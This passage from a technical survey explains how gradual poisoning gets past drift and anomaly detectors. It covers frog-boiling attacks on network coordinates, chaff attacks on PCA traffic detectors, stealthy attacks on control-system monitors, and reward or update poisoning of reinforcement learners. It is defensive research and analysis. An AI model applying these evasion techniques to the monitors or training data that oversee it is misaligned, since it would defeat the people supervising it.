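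**Page-Hinkley.** CUSUM needs a reference value, and an operator may not have one. The Page-Hinkley test uses the average x̄ of all samples so far. After sample t it computes

m(t) = Σ (x(i) − x̄(i) − k), summed over i = 1, …, t

and raises an alarm when m(t) exceeds its lowest value so far by more than h. This is the same calculation as CUSUM with the running average in place of 20 ms. The running average also absorbs false reports, but ever more slowly as the record grows. After 10,000 clean samples, the test still detects the ramp near sample 145 with the same settings. If the monitor starts at the same moment as the attack, the average follows the ramp at half its speed, and the alarm comes near sample 264, again ignoring noise.

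A monitor can also compare the older and newer parts of a window of recent data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the window's length to the rate of change in the data. The window grows while its contents look consistent. When the averages of an older and a newer part differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The paper proves bounds on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives.

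A longer window makes the ramp easier to detect. In a window of 20 samples, the averages of the two halves differ by 0.05 ms, while noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 ms. In a window of 400 samples, the averages differ by 1 ms and the standard deviation falls to 0.1 ms.

Slowing the attack is of limited help against a window that keeps growing, because the attack goes undetected for longer but reaches a smaller bias. A simplified monitor that raises an alarm when the two halves of its window differ by five standard deviations would detect the original ramp after about 250 samples, at a bias of 1.3 ms. It would detect a ramp ten times slower after about 1,170 samples, at a bias of only 0.6 ms. However, ADWIN discards its older data at each cut, so if the operator treats the cut as routine adaptation, the poisoned samples become the new reference.

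**A classifier as the test.** Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The monitor pairs each new sample with one it held back earlier and computes

M = e^c / 1.859^n

where c is the number of correct answers in n pairs. If the distribution has not shifted, the probability that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, whatever the data look like. Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing and on a small free-flying robot, where it detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than an earlier method.

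They also point out that no test can guarantee how soon it will detect a shift, because a tiny shift leaves the old and new data almost indistinguishable. By their formula, the router's M tends to grow only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. With single delay reports, even the best possible classifier reaches that accuracy only once the bias exceeds 0.43 ms. M tends to shrink on clean data and never restarts, so a long clean period before an attack delays the alarm.

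### Distances between new data and the reference

The tests so far check for a change in the average of one measurement. Monitors that track several measurements, or the whole distribution of values, need another way to measure how far new data are from the reference.

The **Mahalanobis distance** takes account of how measurements normally vary together. For a vector of measurements x, with reference mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

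d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose path A shares a congested link with another path C, and their delays have a correlation of 0.9. If both delays are two standard deviations above average, d² is 4.2, but if only A's delay is that high and C's is average, d² is 21. The usual limit for a 1% false-alarm rate with two measurements is 9.21, so the test flags only the second case, although A's delay is the same in both. An attacker who falsifies only A's reports breaks the normal relationship with C.

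The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares two whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio that a sample from p adds to Wald's total, so it measures evidence per sample. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart, it equals δ²/(2σ²).

A moving reference greatly reduces the evidence available to a monitor. Measured against the moving reference D, the average deviation of 0.05 ms supplies 0.00125 units of evidence per report. A monitor that treats the deviations as unrelated samples collects about 1.3 units before the switch, short of the 4.6 that Wald's test requires. Measured against a fixed reference of 20 ms, the same reports supply about 4,290 units.

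The monitor can still recover this information by summing the deviations from D without an allowance or a restart. The sum equals (D − 20)/α, which is 50 ms at the switch. It measures how far D has moved from its starting value, so a monitor that uses it is using a fixed reference.

KL has a practical drawback for monitors that sort delays into histogram bins. If the reference has no delays above 30 ms and the new data contain one, the divergence of the new data from the reference is infinite. The **Jensen-Shannon divergence** avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

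JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It gives the same result in either direction and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance** needs no bins. For every delay t, it compares the share of samples at or below t in the two sets and takes the largest difference. Suppose a monitor compares each window of 50 reports with the previous one. On the ramp, successive windows differ by 0.25 ms on average, a distance of 0.10 between the underlying distributions. Two windows of honest data are more than 0.27 apart about 5% of the time, so a monitor with a limit of 0.27 will rarely detect the ramp. If it instead compares each window with one from before the attack, the distance is 0.79 after 500 samples.

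Using a different distance measure does not solve the problem of a moving reference, and a large distance does not show what caused it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) criticises existing detectors for measuring how much two distributions differ without examining what the new data contain. An attacker can exploit this by injecting a change during a stable period, which triggers a false alarm and any adaptation that follows.

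### How much harm fits below the threshold

An attacker who knows the monitor can adjust the attack to stay below its threshold. Most research on such attackers comes from industrial control, where controllers follow fixed rules instead of learning. The results describe what a monitor lets through, so they also apply to network monitors, but the damage an undetected attack causes depends on the controller.

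Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, simulated a chemical reactor whose pressure had to stay below 3,000 kPa. A model predicted each sensor reading, and a CUSUM monitor accumulated the differences between predictions and reports. The attacker knew the model, the allowance and the threshold, and tried three strategies:

- A surge attack does as much damage as possible at once, then holds S at the threshold.
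- A bias attack adds the same small error to every reading.
- A geometric attack begins with tiny errors that grow by a constant factor, so most of the damage comes at the end.

In a bias attack, the attacker can add at most h/n + k to each sample to stay undetected for n samples. With the router's settings and 1,000 samples, this limit is 0.505 ms. Prolonging the attack therefore does not help the attacker beyond a certain point, because the limit shrinks towards the allowance k as n grows.

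In the reactor, surge attacks did little because S reached the threshold before the reactor had responded much. Geometric attacks worked best, but the attacks that escaped detection did not make the reactor unsafe at the thresholds Cárdenas and colleagues chose. They could use high thresholds because the reactor took at least ten hours to become unsafe, and CUSUM detected ordinary attacks within a couple of hours. CUSUM raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs without an attack. There is much less time to detect an attack on a router that can switch paths after seven false reports.

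*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) turned this approach into a general way to compare monitors. It measured how far an undetected attacker could push the system per unit of time, for a given average time between false alarms. Researchers usually report the share of attacks that a monitor detects, but that share is always zero against an attacker who adapts to every threshold. The paper compared stateless tests, which judge each deviation alone, with stateful tests such as CUSUM.

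In one experiment, an attacker targeted a tank in a room-sized water-treatment plant by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the tank would overflow before the controller closed the inlet. With a stateless test, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused frequent false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented a spill. CUSUM also did better on data from a working water utility and in simulations of power-grid frequency. In the grid simulations, the stateless test did better only at thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues surveyed had used stateless tests.

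The same measure applies to the four monitors on the two-path router. Suppose the attacker can choose the exact value of every report on A, as in the sensor attacks that Urbina and colleagues describe, and wants to raise D as far as possible without triggering an alarm.

| Monitor | Response to the 0.005 ms ramp | Most an undetected attacker can raise D |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations, fixed 20 ms | Flags half of all reports by sample 600 | 3 ms |
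| Three standard deviations, moving reference D | Flags 0.27%, as without an attack | No limit; 5 ms takes about 17 reports |
| CUSUM, fixed 20 ms | Alarm near sample 145 | 1 ms |
| CUSUM, moving reference D | S keeps returning to zero | No limit; 5 ms takes about 90 reports |

The 1 ms for CUSUM comes from a plan that resembles a geometric attack. The attacker holds the reports at 20.5 ms, where S does not grow, until D reaches 20.5. A final report of 25.5 ms then takes S exactly to the threshold and D to 21. Either fixed-reference monitor prevents a switch when the paths are 5 ms apart, but only CUSUM prevents one when they are 2 ms apart. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms than the three-standard-deviation test.

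With a moving reference, the attacker does not need to go slowly. By keeping each report almost 3 ms above the latest estimate, they can make the router switch within 17 reports, compared with 1,009 for the ramp. CUSUM makes this take about five times as long but cannot prevent it.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) proves an advantage of CUSUM over a test on the squared Mahalanobis distance in linear control systems. The lasting error that an attack can cause without raising any alarms is smaller under CUSUM whenever CUSUM's allowance is below the other test's threshold. With two measurements, the allowance is about 2, while the threshold ranges from 4.60 at a 10% false-alarm rate to 9.21 at 1%.

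An attacker can also switch the corruption on and off. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attacks that pause before CUSUM reaches its threshold and resume once its running total has fallen. On the router, one report with 5 ms of false delay adds 4.5 to S, and nine uncorrupted reports bring it back to zero. Without noise, the attacker could repeat this indefinitely, but the average bias would again be only 0.5 ms. According to the paper, such attacks work best where operators tolerate few false alarms and so set a high threshold.

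The usual assumption of normally distributed noise can also make the real false-alarm rate much higher than planned, as *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) notes. The paper uses generalized versions of Chebyshev's inequality to set thresholds that hold for any noise distribution in a broad class. With the ordinary version, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27% for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation requires a limit of about 19 standard deviations instead of 3. The wider limit reduces security, because it would let an attacker add 19 ms to every report on path A.

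### Limits that apply to every detector

Each of these results concerns a particular test, but *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) analyzes what an attacker can do against every possible test. It covers a linear system with normally distributed noise, in which the attacker replaces the commands sent to the machinery.

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than a random guess. A detector that ignores the data and raises alarms 10% of the time will catch 10% of attacks and raise false alarms in 10% of normal cases. Against a strictly stealthy attack, no detector with that false-alarm rate can catch more than 10% of attacks. The weaker notion of ε-stealthiness limits how quickly a detector can improve as data accumulate. If the detector must keep its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level, its false-alarm probability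 can shrink exponentially at a rate of at most ε.

A limit on the rate still lets evidence build up. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) points out that the total KL divergence can then grow in proportion to time, so a detector may eventually find the attack. The paper instead limits the total for as long as the attack lasts. It uses the inequality

best detection rate minus false-alarm rate ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

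where KL is the total divergence between the attacked and normal records. If the total is 0.01, no detector can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points.

This severely restricts an attacker targeting the router. When the noise is 1 ms, a constant bias δ over 1,000 reports gives a total of 500δ², so the inequality guarantees that level of stealth only up to a bias of about 0.0045 ms. An exact calculation for normal noise raises the limit to 0.008 ms. An attacker who needs to move D by 5 ms cannot come close to evading every detector, as long as the operator knows what honest reports look like.

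Systems that become unstable without correction are more exposed, because a tiny error in them grows by itself. Khazraei and Pajic (2023) proved in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* that an attacker who can change all the sensor readings, and who fully knows the system and its state, can do large damage to such a system while remaining stealthy against any detector. This holds if the controller normally keeps the system stable. The router's averaging rule does not have this weakness, because it gradually forgets errors.

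In practice, an attacker only has to evade the particular detector an operator runs. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common schemes for detecting distribution shift miss some shifts, and that an adversary can choose those shifts. For example, a monitor might compare each day's average delay with the average of a clean day. An attacker who can both raise and lower reported delays could add 6 ms to the evening reports and subtract 6 ms from an equal number of night reports. The daily average would not change, but the router would leave path A every evening.

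### Daily cycles and real congestion

A fixed reference did best in every comparison above, but the true delay on path A never changed in those examples. Suppose evening traffic raises it from 20 to 24 ms. A three-standard-deviation test against 20 ms then flags 84% of honest evening reports, and CUSUM gains 3.5 ms per report and raises an alarm after two reports. An operator who gets hundreds of false alarms every evening will soon switch the monitor off or let its reference adjust to the traffic.

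Raising CUSUM's allowance to 4 ms would stop most of the evening alarms. But at night, when the true delay is back to 20 ms, an attacker could raise D to 24.5 ms without triggering an alarm. Using a separate reference for each hour of the day, taken from a trusted week, removes the daily cycle with less loss of sensitivity.

Traffic also changes over months, so the operator has to renew these references, and each new reference can include some poisoned data. If the allowance is 0.5 ms, an attacker can keep the reports 0.5 ms too high indefinitely. If the operator takes a new reference from these reports every month, the attacker can add another 0.5 ms each time and reach path B's 25 ms after about ten renewals. A monitor that renews its reference every few minutes lets the attacker do the same much faster.

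A better prediction of honest behaviour can reduce the conflict. Urbina and colleagues compared models that predict a signal only from its own past with models that also use the commands sent to the system. The first kind is in effect a moving reference, because false readings enter the next prediction. In their power-grid simulations, the models that used commands limited the deviations an undetected attacker could cause to about a tenth of what the other models allowed. In data from the water utility, predictions that also used a second, closely related signal limited an attacker who had compromised only one of the two. For path A, the equivalent would be to predict delay from the amount of traffic the router sends over it. The prediction would then rise with the evening load without depending on the delay reports.

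No analysis of the delay reports alone can distinguish an attack from real congestion that produces the same reports. If growing traffic raised the true delay on A by 0.005 ms per sample, with the same noise, the reports would have the same distribution as under the ramp. The KL divergence between the two cases is zero, so any detector will flag both equally often. CUSUM can show that the reported delay has risen, but the operator needs independent evidence to find out why.

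Traffic counters on the link could help distinguish an attack from congestion. If the reported delays have risen by 3 ms while the load has stayed the same, congestion is a less likely explanation. Delays measured with test packets from a separate host would differ from client reports that were simply false, but would match them if an attacker on the path were really delaying every packet. In that case B is the faster path for as long as the attack lasts, and the router should switch to it. How useful these checks are depends on how much of the system the attacker controls. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls all the sensors and all the machinery can make the readings match the monitor's predictions while driving the system to any state they choose.

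## Experiments on earlier learning systems: network coordinates and traffic anomaly detectors

In the two-path router, an attacker can get past both kinds of test if the monitor's reference follows the data. From about 2008, researchers tried attacks of this kind on systems that estimate the delay between computers and on detectors that look for unusual traffic. Both learn from measurements, but neither uses reinforcement learning, because they choose no actions, receive no rewards, and only correct their estimates as new data arrive. But the experiments provide the most direct comparisons of gradual and sudden poisoning in networks, because the researchers tried both on the same software.

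### How Vivaldi estimates delay

A file-sharing program runs faster if it downloads from nearby machines, but measuring the delay between every pair of machines in a network of 1,000 would take almost 500,000 measurements. A network coordinate system avoids most of this work by giving each machine, or node, a position in an imaginary space. The distance between two positions is the estimated round-trip delay in milliseconds.

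Vivaldi, a widely used system of this kind, has no central server. Each node regularly contacts a few others, measures the round-trip time and receives the position that the other node claims. It then moves as if a spring connected the two. In simplified form, the update is

x ← x + α(r − d)u

Here x is the node's position, r is the measured delay, d is the distance between the two nodes' positions, and u is the unit vector pointing away from the other node. The node moves away if the measured delay is longer than the distance, and closer if it is shorter. As in the router, each update corrects a fraction α of an error.

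An attacker can exploit this by lying about its position. Suppose it is 30 ms from a victim, and the distance between their positions matches that delay. If the attacker claims to be 2 ms further out, d becomes 32 while r stays at 30, and with α = 0.1 the victim moves 0.2 ms towards the attacker. At each contact, the attacker claims to have moved another 2 ms, and the victim follows. Honest nodes pull the victim back, because their measured delays no longer match its position.

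### Frog-boiling on PlanetLab

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues named this method after the story that a frog will not notice slowly heating water. They tested it on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, where 200 to 600 machines were available. The machines ran Pyxida, the version of Vivaldi in the file-sharing program Vuze, with an added filter to reject suspicious updates. After two hours, when the positions had settled, attackers joined and began to move their victims' positions towards a point thousands of milliseconds away.

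The main measure of damage was the median relative error, the typical gap between estimated and actual delay as a fraction of the actual delay. Without attackers, the error was 0.11. With attackers making up 5% of the nodes, it was 0.28 after 2 hours and 0.57 after 14. At 0.57, the system might estimate a 40 ms delay as 63 ms. Under an earlier attack, in which attackers claimed random positions, the error reached at most 0.22 according to the paper's summary, although the detailed results include 0.23.

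The comparison with the random attack is less direct than it appears, because Chan-Tin and colleagues ran that attack with 11% attackers and the filter off. When frog-boiling attackers also made up 11% of the nodes, but with the filter on, the error after 500 minutes was 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the random attack. At that point, frog-boiling did about as much damage to a filtered network as random lies did to an unfiltered one. The damage from frog-boiling also kept growing. After 1,000 minutes the error exceeded 0.5 even with 5% attackers, while under the random attack it was 0.2.

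An attacker can also use small lies to attract traffic. In a variant of the attack, attackers kept claiming positions very close to a victim's. When 11% of the nodes were attackers, one of them was the victim's nearest neighbour 41% of the time after 500 minutes, and almost 60% of the time after a day. In a file-sharing network, the victim would then often request files from an attacker first.

These attackers needed only nodes of their own that could report false positions, not access to anyone else's measurements. Their nodes had to make up a noticeable share of the network, but one person can often run many nodes under false identities, which researchers call a Sybil attack.

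### Why three defences failed

The Mahalanobis filter, which Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed in 2007, uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare each update with earlier ones. A spatial test checks the other node's reported error, the change in its position since its last report, and the measured delay against values from the last 64 rounds. A temporal test uses a similar set of variables from the node's whole lifetime.

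The attackers' position changed by the same small amount every time, so neither test flagged it as unusual. None of the variables directly compares a node's claimed position with the measured delay, so an attacker could move any distance in small steps. A long history did not help, because the temporal test stored the size of earlier changes and not their total. Updates that passed also became part of the record used for later comparisons.

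Stricter thresholds would have rejected more updates from honest nodes. The thresholds Zage and Nita-Rotaru used did not work well on PlanetLab, where delays varied even without an attack, so Chan-Tin and colleagues had to find new ones by experiment.

**The Kalman filter with trusted nodes.** Kaafar and colleagues had proposed a defence in which a few trusted nodes exchange measurements only with each other and calculate from them how the error normally develops in a healthy network. Every other node uses the results in a Kalman filter to predict its next relative error from its earlier ones, and rejects an update if the measured error is too far from the prediction. In the 2009 version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues had already predicted that the defence would offer little protection, because it also accepts any update within a certain range and learns from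 it.

They later simulated an attack that pushed two groups of nodes in opposite directions. Trusted nodes made up 8% of the network, and the attackers moved in steps of 10 ms. With 20% attackers, nodes ended up 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of their own, and the filter flagged very few of the false updates. The trusted nodes supplied honest settings for the filter but did not check the positions other nodes claimed.

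The median relative error hardly changed in this simulation. Chan-Tin and colleagues consider this a strength of the attack because it made the attack hard to notice, but it also means that most delay estimates stayed about as accurate as before. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence of practical harm than the PlanetLab runs.

**Veracity** is a reputation system in which seven other nodes check each node's claimed position by measuring their own delay to it. A position passes if at least four of them find a relative error below 0.4. A second check rejects an update that would change the receiving node's average error, measured against seven random nodes, by more than 20%.

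The attackers used steps of 15 ms on a PlanetLab network of 460 to 480 nodes. With 15% attackers, the ratio of distances rose to 3 and was still growing when the experiment ended. No check failed, because the tolerance of 0.4 let small lies pass. The checking nodes also judged each claim from their own positions, which the attack was moving at the same time.

### Small steps, fast damage

Chan-Tin and colleagues point out that the frog-boiling attack did damage as quickly as earlier attacks, despite being gradual. A node updates its position every ten seconds, or 720 times in two hours. If 5% of the nodes are attackers, it contacts an attacker in about 36 of those updates. Pyxida also keeps recent contacts on a list of neighbours and uses the whole list in each update, so an attacker continues to influence a victim after a single contact.

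They then varied the size of the steps, with 11% attackers and the Mahalanobis filter on. Steps of 2 ms had no visible effect on the error for four hours, while steps of 5 or 10 ms began to raise it after two. After sixteen hours, the error was 0.6 with steps of 10 ms and 0.4 with steps of 50 or 100 ms. Steps of 250 ms failed. The most harmful attack was several times faster than the slowest one tested, but still slow enough for the filter to accept. This agrees with the calculation for the router, where an attacker facing a moving reference gained nothing by going slower than the filter required.

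The four-hour delay is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.28 after only two hours with fewer attackers, so the early figures are less certain than the later ones. The comparison between step sizes does not depend on the early figures.

A defence could also avoid learning normal behaviour from recent updates, for example by using a supervised classifier trained on known attacks. An attacker cannot simply shift what this classifier treats as normal a little at a time, but the classifier needs training examples that resemble the attacks it will face.

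Another option is to check updates against fixed rules, such as the laws of motion that inspired Vivaldi's springs. When springs connect a set of objects at rest and nothing else acts on them, the forces between them cancel and their common centre stays still. False reports that pull many nodes in one direction would break this rule, even if each step is tiny. Fixed rules do not depend on past data, so an attacker cannot change them by poisoning that data. This defence needs a physical model of how honest nodes move, which a controller that learns from delays may not have.

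### A traffic detector that learns from last week

In the coordinate systems, attackers corrupted the estimates that a program uses to choose its peers. Attackers can also poison a traffic anomaly detector so that it misses a later attack. Researchers at Berkeley and Intel studied this on a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

The detector uses principal component analysis, or PCA, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. In a backbone network, the same flows of traffic cross many links, so the loads on those links tend to rise and fall together. In data from Abilene, a US research network, four directions captured most of the variation across 54 link measurements. The detector treats these directions as normal. It tests each five-minute window separately, which makes it a point-in-time detector. It calculates the part of the window's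 traffic that lies outside these directions, called the residual, and raises an alarm if the square of the residual's length exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has only two links, whose loads normally rise and fall by equal amounts. On a graph with one axis for each link, normal readings lie along the diagonal. If a flood adds 6 units to the first link alone, the residual is the distance from the diagonal, which is 6 × sin 45°, or about 4.2 units.

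Before the flood, an attacker can send useless traffic, known as chaff, over the first link in amounts that vary independently of the normal load. If the chaff has twice the variance of the normal traffic on each link, PCA's main direction rotates to only 22.5° from the first link's axis. The same flood then leaves a residual of 2.3 units, because large swings on that link now look normal. Unlike the router poisoning, which shifted an average, this attack mainly inflates the variation, although the added traffic also raises the average.

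### Poisoning in one week or over several

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) assumes that the operator retrains the detector every week. The attacker controls one entry point to the network and can add traffic there, but cannot delay, remove or falsify anyone else's. In a week-long attack, the attacker adds chaff throughout one training week and launches the flood the next. The attack poisons the detector through many small additions, but it starts at full strength and affects only one training period.

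How well the attack works depends on what the attacker knows. The simplest attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker watches the load on the entry link and adds chaff only when the load is above average, adding more as the load rises. This increases the variation more than random timing does for the same amount of chaff. Nelson also considered an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but the case indicates how much an attacker might gain from better information.

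To measure the attacks' success, Nelson simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows between entry and exit points, in every five-minute window of a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When poisoning raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% for the attacker who watched one link and 38% for the attacker with full knowledge. An earlier report on the same project, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave 24% for the attacker who watched one link. It also found that 4% more traffic was enough to double the share of missed floods.

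The fully informed attacker could evade the detector more than 90% of the time by increasing traffic on the links by about 30%. Nelson notes that an operator would probably notice such an increase.

The Boiling Frog attack spreads the poisoning over several training periods, starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Before each retraining, the operator removes all the windows that the current detector flags, but the chaff it misses goes into the next model, which then accepts slightly more. Rubinstein and colleagues found that increasing the volume by 5% from week to week gave a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks, about twice that of the week-long attack with a single 10% increase. A short follow-up by the same group, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that the gradual method needed much less chaff but took moderately longer.

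Nelson compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The 5% and 15% schedules greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to reach the same level. The detector rejected a significant part of the chaff only under the 15% schedule, and only during the first weeks. After that, the poisoning had distorted the detector too much for it to recognise the chaff. Removing flagged data before retraining therefore did little to protect the operator, because the detector flagging it had also learned from poisoned data.

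These results come from simulated floods of one fixed size, added to six months of traffic recorded in 2004. For the week-long attacks, Nelson chose two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector had performed especially well, so the 3.67% figure is a favourable starting point. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had found this kind of detector difficult to tune even without an attacker. The detector's weakness under poisoning may be partly due to PCA's sensitivity to unusual data, and a different detector might resist the same chaff better.

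### What a more robust detector changed

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested that possibility with a detector less sensitive to extreme values. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme readings can inflate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading changes to 100, the standard deviation rises to 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker has to corrupt about half the readings to move the median absolute deviation as far as they like.

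ANTIDOTE also changes how the detector sets its alarm threshold. The usual formula assumes that the residuals are normally distributed, but the real ones included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. ANTIDOTE instead fits a distribution with heavier tails, again using medians.

According to Nelson, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA for the same amount of chaff. It performed almost as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and better with 5% chaff. With more than 20% chaff, ordinary PCA did little better than random guessing at telling floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE's performance stayed fairly stable.

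The fully informed attack, which had worked best against ordinary PCA, worked worst against ANTIDOTE because the attacker had designed the chaff for a different method. Nelson did not test an attacker who designed chaff for ANTIDOTE. The crude attack that added a fixed amount at random times kept more of its effect. It shifted roughly half of the readings, which is close to the point where a median stops being reliable.

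ANTIDOTE also changed how the Boiling Frog attacks progressed, and it helped most against the faster schedules. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the share of missed floods peaked after a few weeks and then fell, as the detector began to reject most of the chaff. At 1% or 2% a week, the share kept rising gradually, although it seemed to level off eventually. ANTIDOTE also discarded more data in general, with a baseline rejection rate of around 10% compared with 5% for ordinary PCA.

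### When honest data limit the attacker

Kloft and Laskov analyzed the problem mathematically in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. A centroid detector stores the average of the data it has accepted and raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a fixed distance from that average. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant point can submit a series of points just inside the limit, each pulling the average a little closer to the target.

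The speed of this attack depends on how the detector discounts old data. Suppose it has accepted 100 delay reports and accepts new ones within 3 ms of its average. If it keeps every report forever, moving the average by 5 ms takes about 430 false reports, and moving it by 15 ms takes about 14,700. If it instead moves its average by a hundredth of the distance to each new report, the same shifts take about 170 and 500 false reports. A detector for changing traffic has to discount old data, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

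Kloft and Laskov showed that poisoning works well when the attacker is unrestricted, but that suitable constraints put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain. They considered attackers who control only part of the traffic, and operators who limit the false-alarm rate. Experiments with recorded web traffic and real exploits confirmed that these bounds were tight.

The two-path router illustrates why a limited share matters. Suppose its monitor rejects reports more than 3 ms from the estimate D, and an attacker who controls 30% of the reports always stays just inside that limit. Honest reports average 20 ms and pull D back. If noise is ignored, D stops rising when the two pulls balance:

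0.3 × 3 = 0.7 × (D − 20)

This gives D = 21.3 ms, far short of the 25 ms at which the router would switch. An attacker who controlled more than half of the reports could raise D by more than 3 ms, and the monitor would start to reject the honest reports rather than the attacker's. An operator who watches the rate of rejected reports could notice this and halt learning from the data, which is one way a limit on false alarms can protect the detector.

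This also helps explain how 5% of the nodes could disrupt Vivaldi. The Mahalanobis filter limited how far an attacker could move between reports, but not how far its claimed position could be from what the measured delay implied. The attackers could therefore have much more influence than their numbers would otherwise have allowed.

Suppose the operator of an industrial plant retrains a detector on recent sensor readings as the equipment changes. An attacker who has compromised one sensor could move its readings step by step from normal values towards those of a planned attack, keeping each step small enough for the current detector to accept. Because that sensor no longer sends honest readings, only readings from sensors outside the attacker's control could keep the detector from shifting too.

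## Experiments on reinforcement learners poisoned during training

A reinforcement learner's actions help determine which data it collects next, so a poisoned update can distort later samples that the attacker never touches. Coordinate systems and traffic detectors, by contrast, learn from whatever data arrive. Researchers have tested poisoning of reinforcement learners mainly in simple computer games and on simulated robots, where a policy's score is easy to measure.

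### Per-step and total budgets

These experiments limit the attacker with a per-step budget, which caps the change to any one sample, and a total budget, which caps either the sum of all the changes or the number of samples or updates the attacker may alter.

Suppose the two-path router receives 10,000 reports on path A, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 ms. One attacker adds 0.5 ms to every report, and another adds 50 ms to 100 of them, so both add 5,000 ms in total. A three-standard-deviation test against a fixed reference flags all 100 of the large changes but only 0.6% of the small ones, compared with 0.27% of honest reports. A monitor that sums the deviations easily detects the small changes, because after 100 reports they add up to 50 ms, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 10 ms.

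The attacker's per-step budget largely determines what a point-in-time test can detect, and the total budget determines how much evidence a sequential test can accumulate. Much of the experimental work on reinforcement learners has tested large changes to a few samples, which is the opposite of gradual poisoning.

### Choosing which updates to corrupt

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attacker does not know how the environment works and can alter batches before the learner uses them, but only a limited number of times.

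For each batch, the attacker computes a harmful change within the per-update limit and simulates the learner's next update with and without it. The difference between the two policies shows how vulnerable the learner is at that moment. For example, if the attacker can still poison 100 of the remaining 1,000 updates, it poisons this one only if the difference ranks in the top tenth of those seen so far. To find harmful changes, the attacker trains its own network on the uncorrupted rewards to estimate how well the learner will do from each state, then uses those estimates to steer the policy towards worse actions.

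The victims were four policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of keeping a table of Q values. They trained on five tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated robot run. The attack reduced the learners' rewards, averaged over ten runs, more than random changes did. In almost every case, it also did more damage than a version of itself that chose the updates at random. Random changes often had little effect and sometimes even helped the learner.

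The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker could not see the learner's policy and had to train an imitation of it. Even then, the attacker knew which learning algorithm the learner used. In two of the games, the attack could also make the learner adopt the attacker's chosen policy of always moving right.

An attacker who spreads small changes evenly over all updates gives up this advantage of timing. But Sun and colleagues ran no detector, so their attacker could concentrate the changes without risking detection. The results show that well-timed poisoning is more efficient, but not whether it is harder or easier to notice.

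### Corrupting rewards without knowing the learner

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes an attacker with much less knowledge. The attacker sees the current state, action and reward, and changes the reward before the learner receives it. It doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment, and has too little memory to learn about them from past data. It also decides at every step, whereas the attacker in the earlier work needs the whole batch first.

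The attack gives the learner a consistent but false set of rewards and relies on the learner to find the best policy for them. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Random timing** adds the same amount to the reward at random steps, whatever the learner does.
- **Action evasion** picks an arbitrary action for each state and penalizes the learner for taking it. In a maze, this may block the only turn that leads to the exit.
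- **Action inducing** also picks an arbitrary action for each state, but penalizes all the others, so the learner comes to follow a random policy.

Random timing fails on the two-path router because adding 10 ms to a random tenth of all packets raises the delay estimates for both paths by 1 ms, so the router still prefers path A. Action evasion could penalize path A alone. Once the router abandoned A, the attacker would need to act only when the router explored. The same effect produces the logarithmic cost bounds for bandits.

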